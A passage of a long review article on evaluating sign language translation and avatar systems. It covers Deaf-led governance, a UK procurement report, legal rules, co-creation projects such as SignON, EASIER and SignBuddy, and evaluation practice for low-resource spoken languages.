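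Their fears had a precedent in video remote interpreting. Grieser said that hospitals adopted it 20 to 25 years ago without the deaf community's input or oversight, and that it has been "extremely harmful". Her account supports the claim that institutions will impose a cheaper service if they can, but it doesn't show how many patients were harmed, or how that compares with the number who would otherwise have had no interpreter.

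In slides for the Colorado board, the Interpreting SAFE-AI Task Force (2024) reported a CSA Research opinion survey in which 40 per cent of 243 end users thought automated interpreting mostly or totally suitable for non-urgent conversations, and 26 per cent for urgent ones. Among organisations that request or provide interpreting, 60 per cent found it suitable for notifications and 57 per cent for scheduling. The survey covered automated interpreting in general, so it doesn't measure Deaf people's views of signing systems, and it recorded opinions about suitability rather than losses.

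### From #DeafSafeAI to Co-SET

The Advisory Group has since become the Coalition for Sign Language Equity in Technology (Co-SET), whose members come from Deaf universities, organisations and associations. With the task force, it published four principles for automated interpreting:

- autonomy for end users
- better safety and wellbeing for end users
- transparency about the quality of the AI
- accountability of companies for errors and harms

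Shaul later said that "end users" was a poor term because it puts Deaf people last in the design process. Co-SET now prefers "principal communicators", which also makes clear that the hearing doctor depends on the translation as much as the Deaf patient does.

In August 2025 the SAFE AI Task Force (2025) and Co-SET released the first part of a toolkit for organisations considering AI interpreting. Its checklists help managers decide when to use AI, when to combine it with people and when to keep a qualified human interpreter. The toolkit is based on a risk framework that Co-SET presented at a summit on sign language and AI, according to MultiLingual's *CoSET SAFE AI Task Force Proposes a Risk Framework for Automated Interpreting*. The framework covers the technology, the people communicating and the type of interaction.

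The framework fits the worked example well, because the same system is riskier for someone who reads English less well, and riskier in a clinic than at a ticket machine. But a checklist estimates risk before anyone uses the system. An organisation could complete it carefully and still not know, a year later, how many patients had misunderstood their treatment. To find out, it would have to record what happened and compare it with the estimate.

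### The British report on procurement

In a September 2025 report, Hickman and colleagues at the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy in Cambridge and at Newcastle University argue that UK public bodies buy BSL systems without Deaf expertise, and that this leads to five harms. The chair of the British Deaf Association and the president of the World Federation of the Deaf wrote the foreword.

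| Harm argued | Evidence given | What would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate communication | Systems learn from interpreters' signing, glosses and models built for English | Comprehension tests, and records of what users did next |
| Erasure of BSL's grammar and regional signs | The same flaws in the training data | Changes in how hearing people understand BSL and how Deaf people sign |
| Harm to deaf children's development | Research showing that children benefit from early, fluent signing | Language progress of children with and without AI tools |
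| Loss of interpreters | Interpreters' reports of underemployment and poor pay | Bookings, pay and numbers of interpreters before and after adoption |
| Loss of trust | Deaf people's past exclusion from public services | Use of a service before and after adoption |

Nothing listed in the last column exists yet. Hickman and colleagues synthesise earlier research and policy and do not count harms to users. The evidence for inaccurate communication is strong, because many tests have shown that systems trained on such data make serious errors. The argument about children is more conditional, as Hickman and colleagues write that AI tools could contribute to language deprivation if they were a child's first exposure to BSL. An app that replaces a qualified teacher might well do so, but one that a family uses alongside lessons might help, and nobody has compared the two.

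Hickman and colleagues describe a cycle in the interpreting profession. An authority buys an AI system because interpreters are scarce. Demand for interpreters falls, so some leave public service work. When the system fails in a complex case, fewer people can step in, and the shortage seems to justify buying more AI. Hickman and colleagues accept that some areas and specialisms lack interpreters, but they say interpreters elsewhere are short of work because of inefficient booking and low rates. If so, better booking might help Deaf people more than an avatar would. Figures on unfilled bookings and idle interpreters in the same region could settle the question.

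Hickman and colleagues come closest to direct observation in one case, where a technology company demonstrated sign language AI at a government meeting attended by ministers and major Deaf organisations. The system could seem to work to people who don't know BSL, but its signing did not meet basic standards of communication. Hickman and colleagues do not name the company or report a test. The case makes it plausible that a buyer who doesn't sign would misjudge such a system, but they report no loss to any user.

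A less convincing criticism is Hickman and colleagues' objection to a developer asking Deaf users to judge an avatar's appearance separately from whether they understood it. They argue that form and meaning are inseparable in BSL. They are right if "appearance" includes the face and body movements that carry grammar. But in the Gallaudet survey by Quandt and colleagues, people found a motion-capture avatar fairly easy to understand and were much less willing to trust it. A single combined question would have hidden that difference.

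The report makes eight recommendations:

1. Set procurement standards specific to BSL, with Deaf linguists involved in testing and suppliers required to disclose their training data.
2. Require a Deaf-led impact assessment before each purchase, including whether AI is appropriate at all.
3. Measure linguistic equity and suppliers' work with Deaf communities as part of a contract's social value.
4. Update the government's guidance on buying BSL systems.
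5. Fund a national network of BSL experts to advise public bodies.
6. Give permanent Deaf advisory groups authority over digital services that affect signers.
7. Create an independent oversight body with a Deaf majority, which can investigate complaints.
8. Make every public body that uses BSL AI publish an annual report, accessible in BSL.

The last two would help most in measuring harms that have so far only been argued. An oversight body could collect complaints from across the country, and the annual reports would include service outcomes and independent tests of accuracy. But people who never notice a wrong translation won't complain, so the reports would also need the kind of follow-up described above.

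Hickman and colleagues state that public bodies can carry out the recommendations within existing frameworks and budgets. This is hard to reconcile with their call for a centrally funded oversight body and new core funding for a network. They also write that inclusive procurement can prevent the harms they identify. Deaf experts would probably catch many bad systems before purchase, as the people at the government meeting did, but no public body has yet tested the whole scheme.

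### Documented incidents

The best-documented recent complaints in the United States concern missing interpreters or human interpreters on a screen, not AI signing. *Civil Rights Group Sues Three Telehealth Providers* (The Hearing Review, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the Equal Rights Center had sued three companies for allegedly failing to provide ASL interpreting and live captions. *Deaf community advocates raise concerns about virtual interpreters in healthcare* (News 12 Westchester, 2026) reported that deaf people and advocates in Westchester, New York, had complained of communication barriers in medical settings despite requests for accommodations. These cases show that the need for access is real, and also where it is tempting to substitute AI for interpreters. A telehealth company that has never offered an interpreter could introduce a signing avatar and call it an improvement,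 and for some calls it might be one.

The clearest example of how poor access can change a decision comes from the courts. *Communication Access in State and Local Courts*, by the US National Association of the Deaf (NAD), describes a grandmother who could not follow a hearing because it had no live captions. The state took custody of her grandson. After the court recognised her as a party to the case, she received captions, argued her side and won custody. It is unclear how much of the change was due to the captions and how much to her new legal status. In another case, a court administrator made a 12-year-old girl interpret at her deaf uncle's trial over a debt. Neither case involved AI.

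The leading dispute over sign language in broadcasting is about White House press briefings. Justice Department lawyers opposed a request for compulsory ASL interpreting, arguing that it would intrude on the president's control of his image and that deaf people had other access, such as captions and transcripts, according to PBS's *Sign language services intrude on Trump's ability to control his image*. A federal court ruled in favour of interpreting. The White House has since argued that the ruling should cover only regularly scheduled briefings, according to The Week's *A free speech debate is raging over sign language*. Captions are in English, a second language for many deaf Americans. A signing avatar could make the argument that deaf people have other access more persuasive to a judge, because a broadcaster could call the avatar's output ASL.

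Companies have used AI to translate rail disruption information into BSL. Hickman and colleagues mention this as an early deployment but do not describe any passenger missing a train because of it.

The small number of reported AI incidents is weak evidence of safety. Few public services use these systems yet, and a passenger who follows a wrong translation may blame the railway. In the invented example, the weaker reader's 15 unnoticed errors would produce no complaints about the translation. People who notice a mistake may not know where to report it. Shaul lists the lack of established complaint channels among the questions raised in the webinars.

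### Legal rules on machine interpreting

Most of the rules that bear on these systems were written for human interpreters. A reference card for judges from Georgia Courts (2025) states that deaf people must have an interpreter in any criminal or civil proceeding. They don't have to arrange or pay for one, and the duty to provide access extends to witnesses and spectators. A deaf person can give up the right only in writing and with the court's approval, so informally agreeing to use a translation app would not be enough. The approval matters because someone who can't see a system's errors can't easily judge whether to rely on it.

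In March 2025, Wisconsin senators introduced a bill that could let courts use AI interpreting, as reported in Slator's *Proposed Wisconsin Bill Could See Courts Introduce AI Interpreting and Translation*. Supporters argue that a shortage of interpreters has forced judges to delay hearings. Delay is also a harm, especially for someone waiting in jail, so a flawed hearing now should be compared with a better one later. In a position statement on remote interpreting in court, the NAD (2023) notes that disability law has usually led courts to provide trained, qualified interpreters, and that video platforms have since affected access for deaf people.

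In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people and to consider how their decisions affect equality. The British Sign Language Act 2022 recognises BSL and makes government departments report on how they promote its use. The duties Hickman and colleagues describe do not fully support their conclusion that Deaf-led procurement is a legal necessity. They want Deaf representatives to have the power to block a purchase. The equality regulator treats engagement with affected communities as implicit in the law, but public bodies can engage with Deaf communities without giving them that power.

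Some governments regulate the decision to use AI rather than the quality of its interpreting. Canada requires impact assessments for federal systems that automate decisions, and the EU's AI Act requires fundamental rights assessments for certain high-risk uses. Companies can also restrict their own products, as Google has done with SL2T. An assessment designed for systems that decide benefit claims may not cover a translation app on a doctor's phone, even though the doctor's decision depends on the app's translation.

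Standards for interpreters leave a similar gap. On 20 May 2026, Louisiana introduced minimum qualifications and registration for all sign language interpreters, including those in health care, education and courtrooms, according to the Louisiana Commission for the Deaf's *A Historic Milestone for Communication and Language Access*. If such rules apply only to people, a hospital could replace a registered interpreter with software that has never passed any test. If they also cover software, regulators would have to decide what it must demonstrate to qualify, and an average error rate would not be enough.

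## Consultation, co-creation and Deaf leadership

Before anyone can test a sign language system, somebody has to decide what it must do and what counts as failure. Deaf people may help make that decision or only take part in the test that follows. Papers use phrases such as "involving the Deaf community" for very different roles, and the clearest way to tell them apart is to ask who decides. The table illustrates these roles with a test of signed train announcements.

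| Role of Deaf participants | What they do in the test | Who decides what it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying data | Film the signing that the avatar copies | Researchers |
| Rating a finished system | Score the avatar's announcements | Researchers |
| Being consulted | Warn that the sign for "Hanover" can also mean "blue" | Researchers, who may ignore the warning |
| Sharing decisions | Agree with researchers that missing "cancelled" is a failure | Both |
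| Leading | Choose what to test, hire the engineers and stop the project if necessary | Deaf people |

Deaf participants' roles differ most when they disagree with the researchers. *SignGPT* asked its 12 Deaf raters to ignore rendering artefacts as far as possible and gave them one scale for meaning and one for smoothness, so a rater who thought badly drawn fingers were the avatar's worst fault had no scale for recording it. An advisory committee, such as the one for Google's sign-to-text feature, shares decisions only if it can change or delay a release.

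### Levels of participation

Co-creation is the usual word for shared decisions. Lepp, Shterionov and De Sisto (2025), in *User Involvement in the Research and Development Life Cycle*, define it as work to which users contribute as equal partners. They measure how close a project comes to this on a scale from −1 to 4, which they and a colleague adapted from design research. The following list matches each level with a project that fits it. Lepp and colleagues rated only the first project themselves.

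- Level −1, denigration: hearing researchers decide alone, against the community's interests or unaware of them. For DeepASL, a 2017 translation system, the participants were 11 hearing people who had learned some ASL in three-hour tutorials.
- Level 0, neglect: hearing researchers decide alone and ignore or dismiss the community's interests. Lepp and colleagues also put projects here, or at level 1, if signers only collect or process data. In *CNSL-bench*, a professor of sign language linguistics and three students, one of them hearing-impaired, carried out a human assessment that the researchers had set.
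- Level 1, learning about: researchers ask for opinions but need not act on them. *SignBot* (2025) presents a signing robot. Deaf and hard-of-hearing people judged it from documents and video recordings, without interacting with it. Their feedback went into a list of limitations, which includes the robot's lack of facial expressions and lip movements.
- Level 2, learning from: researchers take opinions seriously but make the final decision. SignON, an EU project to build a translation app, dropped some planned uses after deaf people rejected them.
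- Level 3, learning together: the two sides negotiate the main aims and make most decisions jointly. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Technical Metrics*, did this for their evaluation, which four Deaf co-researchers helped to design.
- Level 4, working as equals: at 4a, the partners build a consortium together and teach each other. At 4b, they are equal but users do not take part in every step, or the group does not reflect the community's diversity. At 4c, users are equal partners throughout. Vandendriessche, Brosens and colleagues (2026) describe SignBuddy, a Flemish project that fits 4b, because a deaf-led organisation shared the main decisions but left the design of the neural networks to a university.

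The highest level on the scale is equality, so it has no level for a Deaf-run organisation that hires hearing engineers and makes every decision itself. Yet the European Union of the Deaf and Desai and colleagues want Deaf leadership. Giving a whole project a single level also hides differences between its stages. Lepp and colleagues therefore reviewed 111 papers on sign language translation and recorded whether users took part in each stage of the work.

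| Stage | Papers with user involvement, out of 111 |
|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 1 |
| Building the dataset | 22 |
| Designing and training the model | 1 |
| Evaluation | 17 |

Signers mostly became involved after others had decided what to build. Even then, only eight of the 17 evaluations included deaf people, according to the breakdown of participants. Others relied on interpreters, linguists, teachers, hearing people or people whose expertise was unclear.

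Lepp and colleagues drew the papers for their review from two earlier surveys of the technology, kept only the open-access ones, and covered nothing after 2023. They acknowledge that these choices may have excluded some work with more co-creation. They could count only the involvement that papers mention. Their labels can also be harsh. They gave −1, "denigration", to a 2020 paper that trained a model on existing recordings of nine signers, a standard procedure in the field. Its researchers may have neglected the Deaf community, but that label suggests something worse.

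### SignON and EASIER

In 2018, the EU invited proposals for mobile apps that translate between signed and spoken languages, and required projects to work with users. The European Union of the Deaf joined 13 applications, and the EU funded two of them, SignON and EASIER. Both ran from January 2021 to December 2023.

| | SignON | EASIER |
|---|---|---|
| EU grant | €5.6 million | €4 million |
| Partner organisations | 17 | 14 |
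| Sign languages | 5 | 7 |
| Role of the European Union of the Deaf | Led co-creation and user response | Led user involvement |
| Deaf academic as principal investigator | No | No |
| Deaf members of the advisory board | 4 of 6, unpaid | 2 of 4, unpaid |
| Planned tests of prototypes with users during development | None | Two rounds |

*Project SignON*, an article in the trade magazine MultiLingual, contrasts the project with technology that developers build without the Deaf community. *Lessons in co-creation* (De Meulder, Van Landuyt and Omardeen, 2024) gives a more mixed account from the inside. Van Landuyt, who is deaf, and Omardeen, who is hearing, worked on both projects for the European Union of the Deaf. De Meulder, a deaf academic, discussed the projects with them over several years. The paper relies on informal observations that they did not originally plan to collect or record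 systematically, and other partners might remember some events differently.

SignON defined co-creation as collaboration on equal terms, with continuous exchange of information from the start. It held focus groups and public events in several countries, but it did not plan to show users the technology as it developed. Most events had 30 people or fewer, including staff. The audience heard presentations about the project, then discussed an app they had not tried.

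Even so, the discussions changed the app's intended uses. SignON had planned to use it in conversations between clients and service providers, and had considered emergency news. Partly because users rejected some of these uses, the consortium limited itself to low-risk situations and chose hospitality for its main demonstration. Users could reject a use without seeing the app, but they needed to see it to judge the quality of its signing.

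EASIER showed its avatar, app and translation models to users halfway through the second and third years. In the first round, users discussed examples in focus groups. In the second, they filled in surveys about the avatar and the app and could add comments, while professional translators rated the translations. Their feedback helped the developers refine the avatar's mouthing and the order of steps in the app. The European Union of the Deaf made sure that participants knew they were judging unfinished work.

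Some partners did not want to show unfinished work. Deaf viewers had disliked the animated stick figures shown in a previous project, and researchers from that project resisted using similar videos in a rating task. De Meulder and colleagues argue that poor ratings are useful because they show funders how far the technology has got. A bad result might persuade the European Commission to fund better data before another translation app.

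Project teams also learned that the choice of facilitator affects who takes part. The European Union of the Deaf, whose staff were mostly white, asked an outside group, Saved By The Sign, to recruit and lead a focus group of deaf people from ethnic minorities. In one evaluation round, the only group known to include non-binary participants had a non-binary facilitator. Some deafblind and older participants preferred individual interviews to group discussion, so project teams would have heard less from them if they had used only group sessions.

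Outsiders can't fully check whether EASIER did what its users asked, because the project kept the report on its first focus groups confidential. The concern was that readers might identify people from quotations. One participant, for example, had mentioned working on an earlier sign language project, which could be enough to identify someone in a small community. That is a good reason for confidentiality, but it means the public has to rely on the researchers' account of what users said.

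### The questions each side asks

Equal partners also need to understand each other. *Exploring Collaboration to Center the Deaf Community in Sign Language AI* (Kamikubo, Glasser and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 35 machine learning practitioners and 10 ASL signers. Only 31 per cent of the practitioners answered all the terminology questions correctly, and 51 per cent thought "hearing impaired", a term the Deaf community rejects, was appropriate.

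One of these errors, made by sixty per cent of the practitioners, was the belief that most deaf people who sign are bilingual. It matters for evaluation because someone who assumes that signers are fluent in English will see no problem with an English questionnaire. How wrong the belief is depends on what counts as bilingual, since Desai and colleagues stress that many signers read and write the majority language.

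The groups also had different priorities. Nine of the ten signers listed real-time translation from signing into speech as a priority, and one chose sign language understanding. Among practitioners, understanding was the most popular topic, at 57 per cent. The difference may partly reflect vocabulary, because a translator has to understand signing, and "understanding" is a technical label for a research area. The signers' answers complicate the argument by Desai and colleagues that researchers concentrate too much on translation, although a sample of ten is too small to settle the question.

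The signers said communication access was their biggest barrier to working with hearing people. Interpreting was limited and uneven, and written messages lost nuance. A Deaf co-researcher with an equal vote can therefore still miss much of the discussion that precedes it.

Kamikubo and colleagues paired eight ASL experts with eight machine learning experts. Each pair used a method called starbursting, in which people produce questions about a project instead of solutions. The sessions produced 150 questions on ten themes, which the researchers published for other teams to use. The ASL experts generally asked why a project should exist, whom it affects and what might go wrong, while the machine learning experts asked about objectives, limits and what the project would deliver. On data collection, for example, ASL experts asked "Who should we recruit?" and machine learning experts asked "What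 are our resources?"

These questions could stop a team from choosing an easy test just because data for it exists. But they are an input to a project, and no system was evaluated in the sessions. To measure the value of the questions, researchers would have to give them to some teams and not others, then compare the tests the teams designed.

### A pass mark set by the Flemish Sign Language Centre

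SignBuddy, a joint project of the deaf-led Flemish Sign Language Centre and Ghent University, produced a test. The partners wanted to let people look up a sign in the online Flemish Sign Language–Dutch dictionary by performing it in front of a webcam. The Centre coordinated the project and applied for the funding together with the university. The partners made most decisions jointly, and the Centre led the interface design.

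The Centre also decided how well the search had to perform before it could go into the dictionary. The right sign had to appear on the first screen of results, which holds six or nine videos, at least two times in three and ideally more than 70 per cent of the time. This target applied to correctly executed signs and a search of the whole dictionary of more than 11,000 signs. The measure, called recall, suits users because they can recognise the sign they are looking up among a few videos.

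On the university's existing test recordings, the system's top six results included the right sign 69.6 per cent of the time, above the minimum. But in those recordings, non-signers performed only ten signs, which researchers had chosen to be easy. The partners therefore built SignBuddy to collect recordings for a harder test. Visitors to the dictionary website watched a sign, copied it and sent in the keypoints without the video. In about a year, they contributed 1,868 recordings of 377 signs.

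| Recordings | Right sign in the top six, whole dictionary |
|---|---|
| Old test set, ten signs by non-signers | 69.6% |
| SignBuddy, people proficient in sign language | 53.4% |
| SignBuddy, everyone else | 41.4% |

The system failed the new test after passing the old one. Some of the drop in performance comes from bad recordings. Slow computers lost frames, the keypoint software confused hands that touched each other, and some visitors deliberately signed something else to see what would happen. But a dictionary search has to work on old computers, so some of these failures would also affect real users.

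The partners then decided to launch, because recordings with more frames had often met the Centre's minimum. They changed the recording process to capture more frames, added a check that the user's head and elbows are visible, and increased the number of results from six to nine. A new test would have been more convincing, but Vandendriessche and colleagues give no new recall figure for the revised search. The recordings with more frames may also have come from people who had better equipment and signed more carefully.

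After each search, SignBuddy also let visitors compare their own sign with the system's highest-ranked wrong answer and say whether the handshape, location, movement and mouth pattern matched. Signers said the mouth pattern did not match in 78 per cent of cases, which the researchers expected because the model receives no detailed information about the mouth. Signers found the movement similar in only 31 per cent, much less often than handshape or location. The model apparently gives too little weight to movement, which a recall score alone would not have revealed.

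Two of SignBuddy's design choices are debatable. It asks people how well they sign but not whether they are deaf, because some people who lose their hearing later in life never learn to sign. That makes sense for testing recognition, but it prevents a separate score for Deaf signers. During data collection, the system searched only 1,000 signs so that it would succeed more often and people would keep contributing. The partners wanted to manage expectations, but limiting the search gave contributors too good an impression of it.

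### Seven criteria for Chinese signing

Liu and colleagues involved Deaf people in choosing the evaluation criteria. They studied Chinese natural sign language, which differs from signing that follows Mandarin. Its signers, for example, put question words at the end of a clause and mark negation with the face, head and hands at the same time.

The team built a prototype that translates written Chinese into HamNoSys, a notation for the form of signs. The prototype then turns the notation into body poses and the poses into video. Researchers would usually score such a system with BLEU, image similarity, the accuracy of the symbols or the length of the output. In five workshops, the researchers and four Deaf co-researchers developed seven criteria instead:

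- comprehension, both as viewers rate it and as their paraphrases show it
- fluency over time
- grammatical use of space
- signals from the face and body
- expressiveness
- mental demand
- acceptance

In the main study, 24 native signers watched statements, questions and negative sentences, some from the prototype and some from a human signer. The prototype had got 80.6 per cent of its HamNoSys symbols right, but viewers correctly paraphrased only 24.5 per cent of its clips.

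These percentages measure different things, but both can be true. If errors fell at random, a sign written with six symbols would be entirely correct about 27 per cent of the time (0.806⁶). In practice, some wrong symbols don't matter.

Viewers correctly paraphrased 24.5 per cent of the prototype's clips and only 37.6 per cent of the human signer's, which is very low for native signers watching a person. Single sentences without context, strict marking or regional differences might explain the low human score. The prototype reached about 65 per cent of the human level, much better than its raw score suggests, but the test may have been too hard to measure either signer well.

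Viewers also rated their understanding of the AI clips higher than their paraphrases justified, which the Deaf co-researchers called "pseudo-understanding". This is direct evidence that self-ratings can hide misunderstanding.

Among the other criteria, the gaps between viewers' ratings of the human signer and the prototype were largest for fluency (0.86 points) and the use of space (0.82), followed by signals from the face and body (0.53) and expressiveness (0.44). Mental demand for the AI clips rose from 32.7 out of 100 for statements to 43.0 for negative sentences, while for the human signer it fell as sentences became more complex. Eighteen of the 24 viewers would accept AI signing for announcements in shopping centres or on public transport, but not for medical instructions or personal conversations.

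The new criteria led to a very different assessment of the prototype. The study could not show whether co-designed criteria rank rival systems differently, because it compared one system with a person, and a measure of similarity to human signing would also put the person first. Evaluating several generators with both sets of criteria would answer the question, as Jiang and colleagues did with automatic scores and Deaf raters.

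The four co-researchers' judgements agreed well with those of the 24 participants, which suggests that they had not simply built their own preferences into the test. But the participants joined online and tended to be young and active on the internet. Older signers, or people who rarely use such technology, might have added criteria or weighted them differently.

### What involvement costs Deaf people

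The European Union of the Deaf had one staff member for project work when the 2018 funding call opened. It used its own funds to pay interpreters for planning meetings on several proposals, because a project has no access budget until it wins a grant. Eleven of the 13 proposals it joined won no funding. It refused to join others that it considered tokenistic or unrealistic.

Deaf staff on the funded projects did a lot of unplanned work. They arranged interpreters when other partners forgot, and taught EASIER's hearing communications team how to make material for deaf audiences. For SignON's event in Madrid, Van Landuyt, a Belgian living in Spain, used his personal contacts because the Spanish partners seemed to have none in the signing community. Some hearing colleagues also pressed deaf staff to take part in data collection. De Meulder and colleagues report that this took time from the jobs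 deaf staff were paid to do. Others in Deaf Studies call such work the "deaf tax".

Pay for participants varies widely. EASIER paid the people who evaluated its prototypes, but its first focus groups were made up of volunteers. SignON did not pay the audiences at its events. *CNSL-bench* paid $30 for about two hours, or about $15 an hour, while the FSboard rate works out at $25 to $38 an hour. The five professional signers who judged SeRV were not paid. Prices differ between countries, but that does not explain why some participants received no payment.

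An hourly fee also covers only the session. SignBuddy made the Centre's translation, consultation and community contact a recognised part of the project. Vandendriessche and colleagues still say that co-creation most easily becomes unequal in this work, because the deaf partners consistently did it.

The same Deaf advisers also receive too many requests. If 12 projects in a small country each wanted four Deaf advisers for five half-day workshops, and only 16 people had the right experience, each adviser would average 15 half-days, not counting preparation or travel. De Meulder and colleagues warn of this "co-creation fatigue" in Europe, where research money for sign language AI goes to a few small countries. *Including Signed Languages in Natural Language Processing* encouraged researchers in 2021 to contact deaf students, schools for the deaf and deaf linguists. This is good advice for one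 team, but it burdens the people contacted when dozens of teams follow it.

Part of this demand is unnecessary. SignON and EASIER asked deaf people in different countries similar questions about similar, rudimentary technology, and some partners found the sessions redundant. Projects could share the answers to general questions, such as where people would accept an avatar, and hold new sessions only on what differs between languages. SignBuddy reduced the pressure by recruiting through a public website as well as through the deaf researchers' contacts.

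Serving on a board can also take up people's time without giving them influence. Deaf people had a majority on SignON's scientific advisory board, but the project had no plans for users to test the technology during development. According to De Meulder and colleagues, the boards gave limited but valuable advice, particularly before reviews by the European Commission. Influence among Deaf people can also become too concentrated. Project partners sometimes prioritised the European Union of the Deaf's opinion over those of other deaf people in the room. The organisation declined to speak for groups it did not represent, for example on how to depict a non-binary avatar.

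Like Desai and colleagues, De Meulder and colleagues want more deaf researchers in charge instead of a deaf person on every project, and they also call for training in AI. Few deaf people in Europe have technical training in machine learning, so during the transition, leadership could fall on the same overworked group for some years. SignBuddy suggests a partial answer, because the Centre chose the goal, set the pass mark and decided how to approach the community without needing to design neural networks. Few people combine lived experience with expertise in linguistics and in translation or interpreting, and *Cripping AI* similarly argues that evaluation requires a team that has all of these.

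### Did involvement improve the evaluation?

A better evaluation predicts more accurately what will happen when Deaf people use a system. To show that involving Deaf people caused the improvement, researchers would need to compare the evaluation with the test they would have used otherwise. None of these projects made that comparison directly.

SignBuddy comes closest to showing that Deaf involvement changed an evaluation, because its old test allows a before-and-after comparison. The Centre's pass mark covered well-executed signs from the whole dictionary, which the old recordings could not test. The system passed on the old recordings and failed on the new ones. However, the Ghent researchers also suspected that the old test was too easy, so a hearing team might have replaced it anyway. The Centre's clearest contribution was the pass mark itself, which set a minimum for the system to meet.

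In the Chinese study, the co-researchers helped build a test that exposed a large difference between symbol accuracy and understanding, though researchers who had read the Berlin study could have tested comprehension without co-researchers. In SignON, community involvement changed the app's purpose but contributed little to testing it. EASIER's users improved the avatar's mouthing, which is stronger evidence of better design than of better evaluation.

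Most of this evidence also comes from people with a stake in it. Vandendriessche and colleagues evaluated their own project. Shterionov helped develop the participation scale and was one of the leaders of SignON. Brosens, from the Flemish Centre, commented on a draft of the account by De Meulder and colleagues, and SignBuddy then set out to follow the lessons in that account. In its 2025 report, which draws on workshops and written contributions from national associations, the European Union of the Deaf thanks Lepp, Van Landuyt and Omardeen. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it means few outsiders have checked whether co-creation works.

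Researchers could test whether co-design improves an evaluation without spending much more money. Before the first workshop, the technical team would publish the evaluation it planned to run. After the workshops, it would run both that evaluation and the co-designed one on the same five or six systems. A separate group of Deaf people would then use the systems for real tasks, such as finding the right platform after an announcement. If the co-designed test ranked the systems closer to how well people managed the tasks, the workshops had improved the evaluation. If the two tests did equally well, the researchers could still compare the faults each one revealed, and ask whether the Deaf co-researchers' time would have been better spent on something else.

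## Evaluation methods from other small language communities

Speakers of many spoken languages face similar problems. The engineers who build tools for them have little data, often can't read the output, and score it with measures designed for English. Some of these languages have few speakers, such as Bribri in Costa Rica, with about 7,000. Others have many speakers but little data. Igbo has about 27 million speakers, but its Wikipedia had 1,487 articles in 2020.

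Three long-running efforts have handled evaluation very differently. Masakhane is a volunteer research community for African languages. Te Hiku Media is a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that builds its own speech recognition. AmericasNLP is an academic workshop that runs competitions, called shared tasks, on Indigenous languages of the Americas.

| | Masakhane (2020) | Te Hiku Media (2024) | AmericasNLP (2025 and 2026) |
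|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the task | Participants, for the languages they wanted | The broadcaster, which belongs to five tribes | Academic organisers |
| Who judged | 11 volunteers, often with family or friends | Two or three Māori language and data specialists, with engineers | Paid bilingual speakers in 2025, and judges who saw only the top systems in 2026 |
| Who controls the data | Published openly | Te Hiku, under its own licence | Published openly |
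| Effect on a system | None reported | Stopped a release until engineers fixed a fault | Ranked experimental systems |

### Masakhane's volunteer correctors

By 2020 Masakhane had more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries, and people could join without research training. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) describes how 33 participants built translation models for the languages they valued most. Most of the training and test text came from a collection written for missionary purposes, so a good score might only show that a model could translate religious prose.

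Eleven volunteers therefore tried the models on a COVID-19 survey and on TED talks. A model translated each English sentence, and a speaker of the language corrected the result. A program then compared the two versions. One of its measures was:

HTER = number of edits / number of words in the corrected translation

An HTER of 0 means that the volunteer changed nothing. An HTER above 1 means that the volunteer made more edits than the sentence has words, so translating from scratch would probably have been quicker. The volunteers corrected 707 translations into nine languages in ten days. The program also calculated BLEU, using the corrected version as the reference.

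| Language | BLEU, religious test set | BLEU against corrections, COVID-19 survey | BLEU against corrections, TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 22.3 | 0.3 | not tested |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 23.3 | 3.0 | 9.8 |
| Luo | 34.3 | not tested | 7.9 |
| Igbo | 34.9 | 11.9 | 33.7 |
| Yoruba | 38.6 | 85.9 | 49.2 |
| Swahili | 48.9 | not tested | 60.5 |

Nekoto and colleagues conclude that the religious test set overstated translation quality for every language except Yoruba. The low scores are strong evidence of overstatement, because a corrected translation keeps any acceptable wording, so scoring against it normally gives a higher BLEU than scoring against an independent translation. For the same reason, Swahili's higher score doesn't show whether the religious test set overstated or understated the quality of the Swahili translations.

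The Yoruba figure may also be unreliable. The Yoruba volunteer made only about nine edits per 100 words on the survey, compared with 51 on the talks. The model may have done better on the survey, or the volunteer may have accepted imperfect sentences. Only Hausa had two sets of corrections, which agreed modestly (rank correlation 0.56).

Speakers also found problems that a score would not have shown. The Igbo model mixed dialects, so the evaluator had to choose one. The evaluators also had to work out how to type Igbo's accents without a suitable keyboard. Nekoto and colleagues don't report that any model changed as a result, but the corrected survey questions were ready to send to respondents.

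A later paper, *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026), shares an author with the Masakhane paper and tests cultural knowledge with questions built from Indigenous sources and checked by native speakers. Most models lacked this knowledge even when they answered in English, and switching to Igbo mainly made their language worse. The researchers also found that multiple-choice questions let models appear to understand when they were only matching patterns, and they recommend human evaluation as the standard.

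### The model that Te Hiku Media held back

Te Hiku Media has recorded Māori speech since 1990. Before running a public campaign to collect training data for its first speech recogniser, it explained its purpose to elders and recorded their voices. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that more than 2,500 people then signed up in ten days and read over 200,000 phrases. This produced more than 300 hours of labelled speech.

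*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Te Hiku team decides whether to release a new version. Engineers first calculate the word error rate, which is the number of errors as a percentage of the words in the correct transcript. Language specialists then read the transcripts, because the error rate sometimes falls even as the language gets worse. The two groups meet to decide what to fix. Over several versions, the rate fell from 27 to 10 per cent, while the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000.

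One version kept losing text when a second person began to speak. The specialists built a one-hour test from radio news, which switches between a presenter and interview clips. The engineers then trained a new model on recordings of different speakers joined together. The new model handled the switches better and had a lower word error rate.

But the new model was worse at handling part of the local dialect. Native speakers in the Far North commonly pronounce "wh" as "h", so they say "hakarongo" for *whakarongo* (to listen), although everyone spells it the same way. Earlier models had handled this pronunciation. The new one sometimes split such words, turning *whakamua* (forward) into "haka mua", which makes no sense.

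An invented example shows how the error rate can hide this. Suppose the old model makes 120 errors in 1,000 words. The new model fixes 40 errors at speaker changes but splits ten regional words in two. Each split counts as one wrong word and one extra word, which adds 20 errors. The total falls to 100, so the error rate improves from 12 to 10 per cent.

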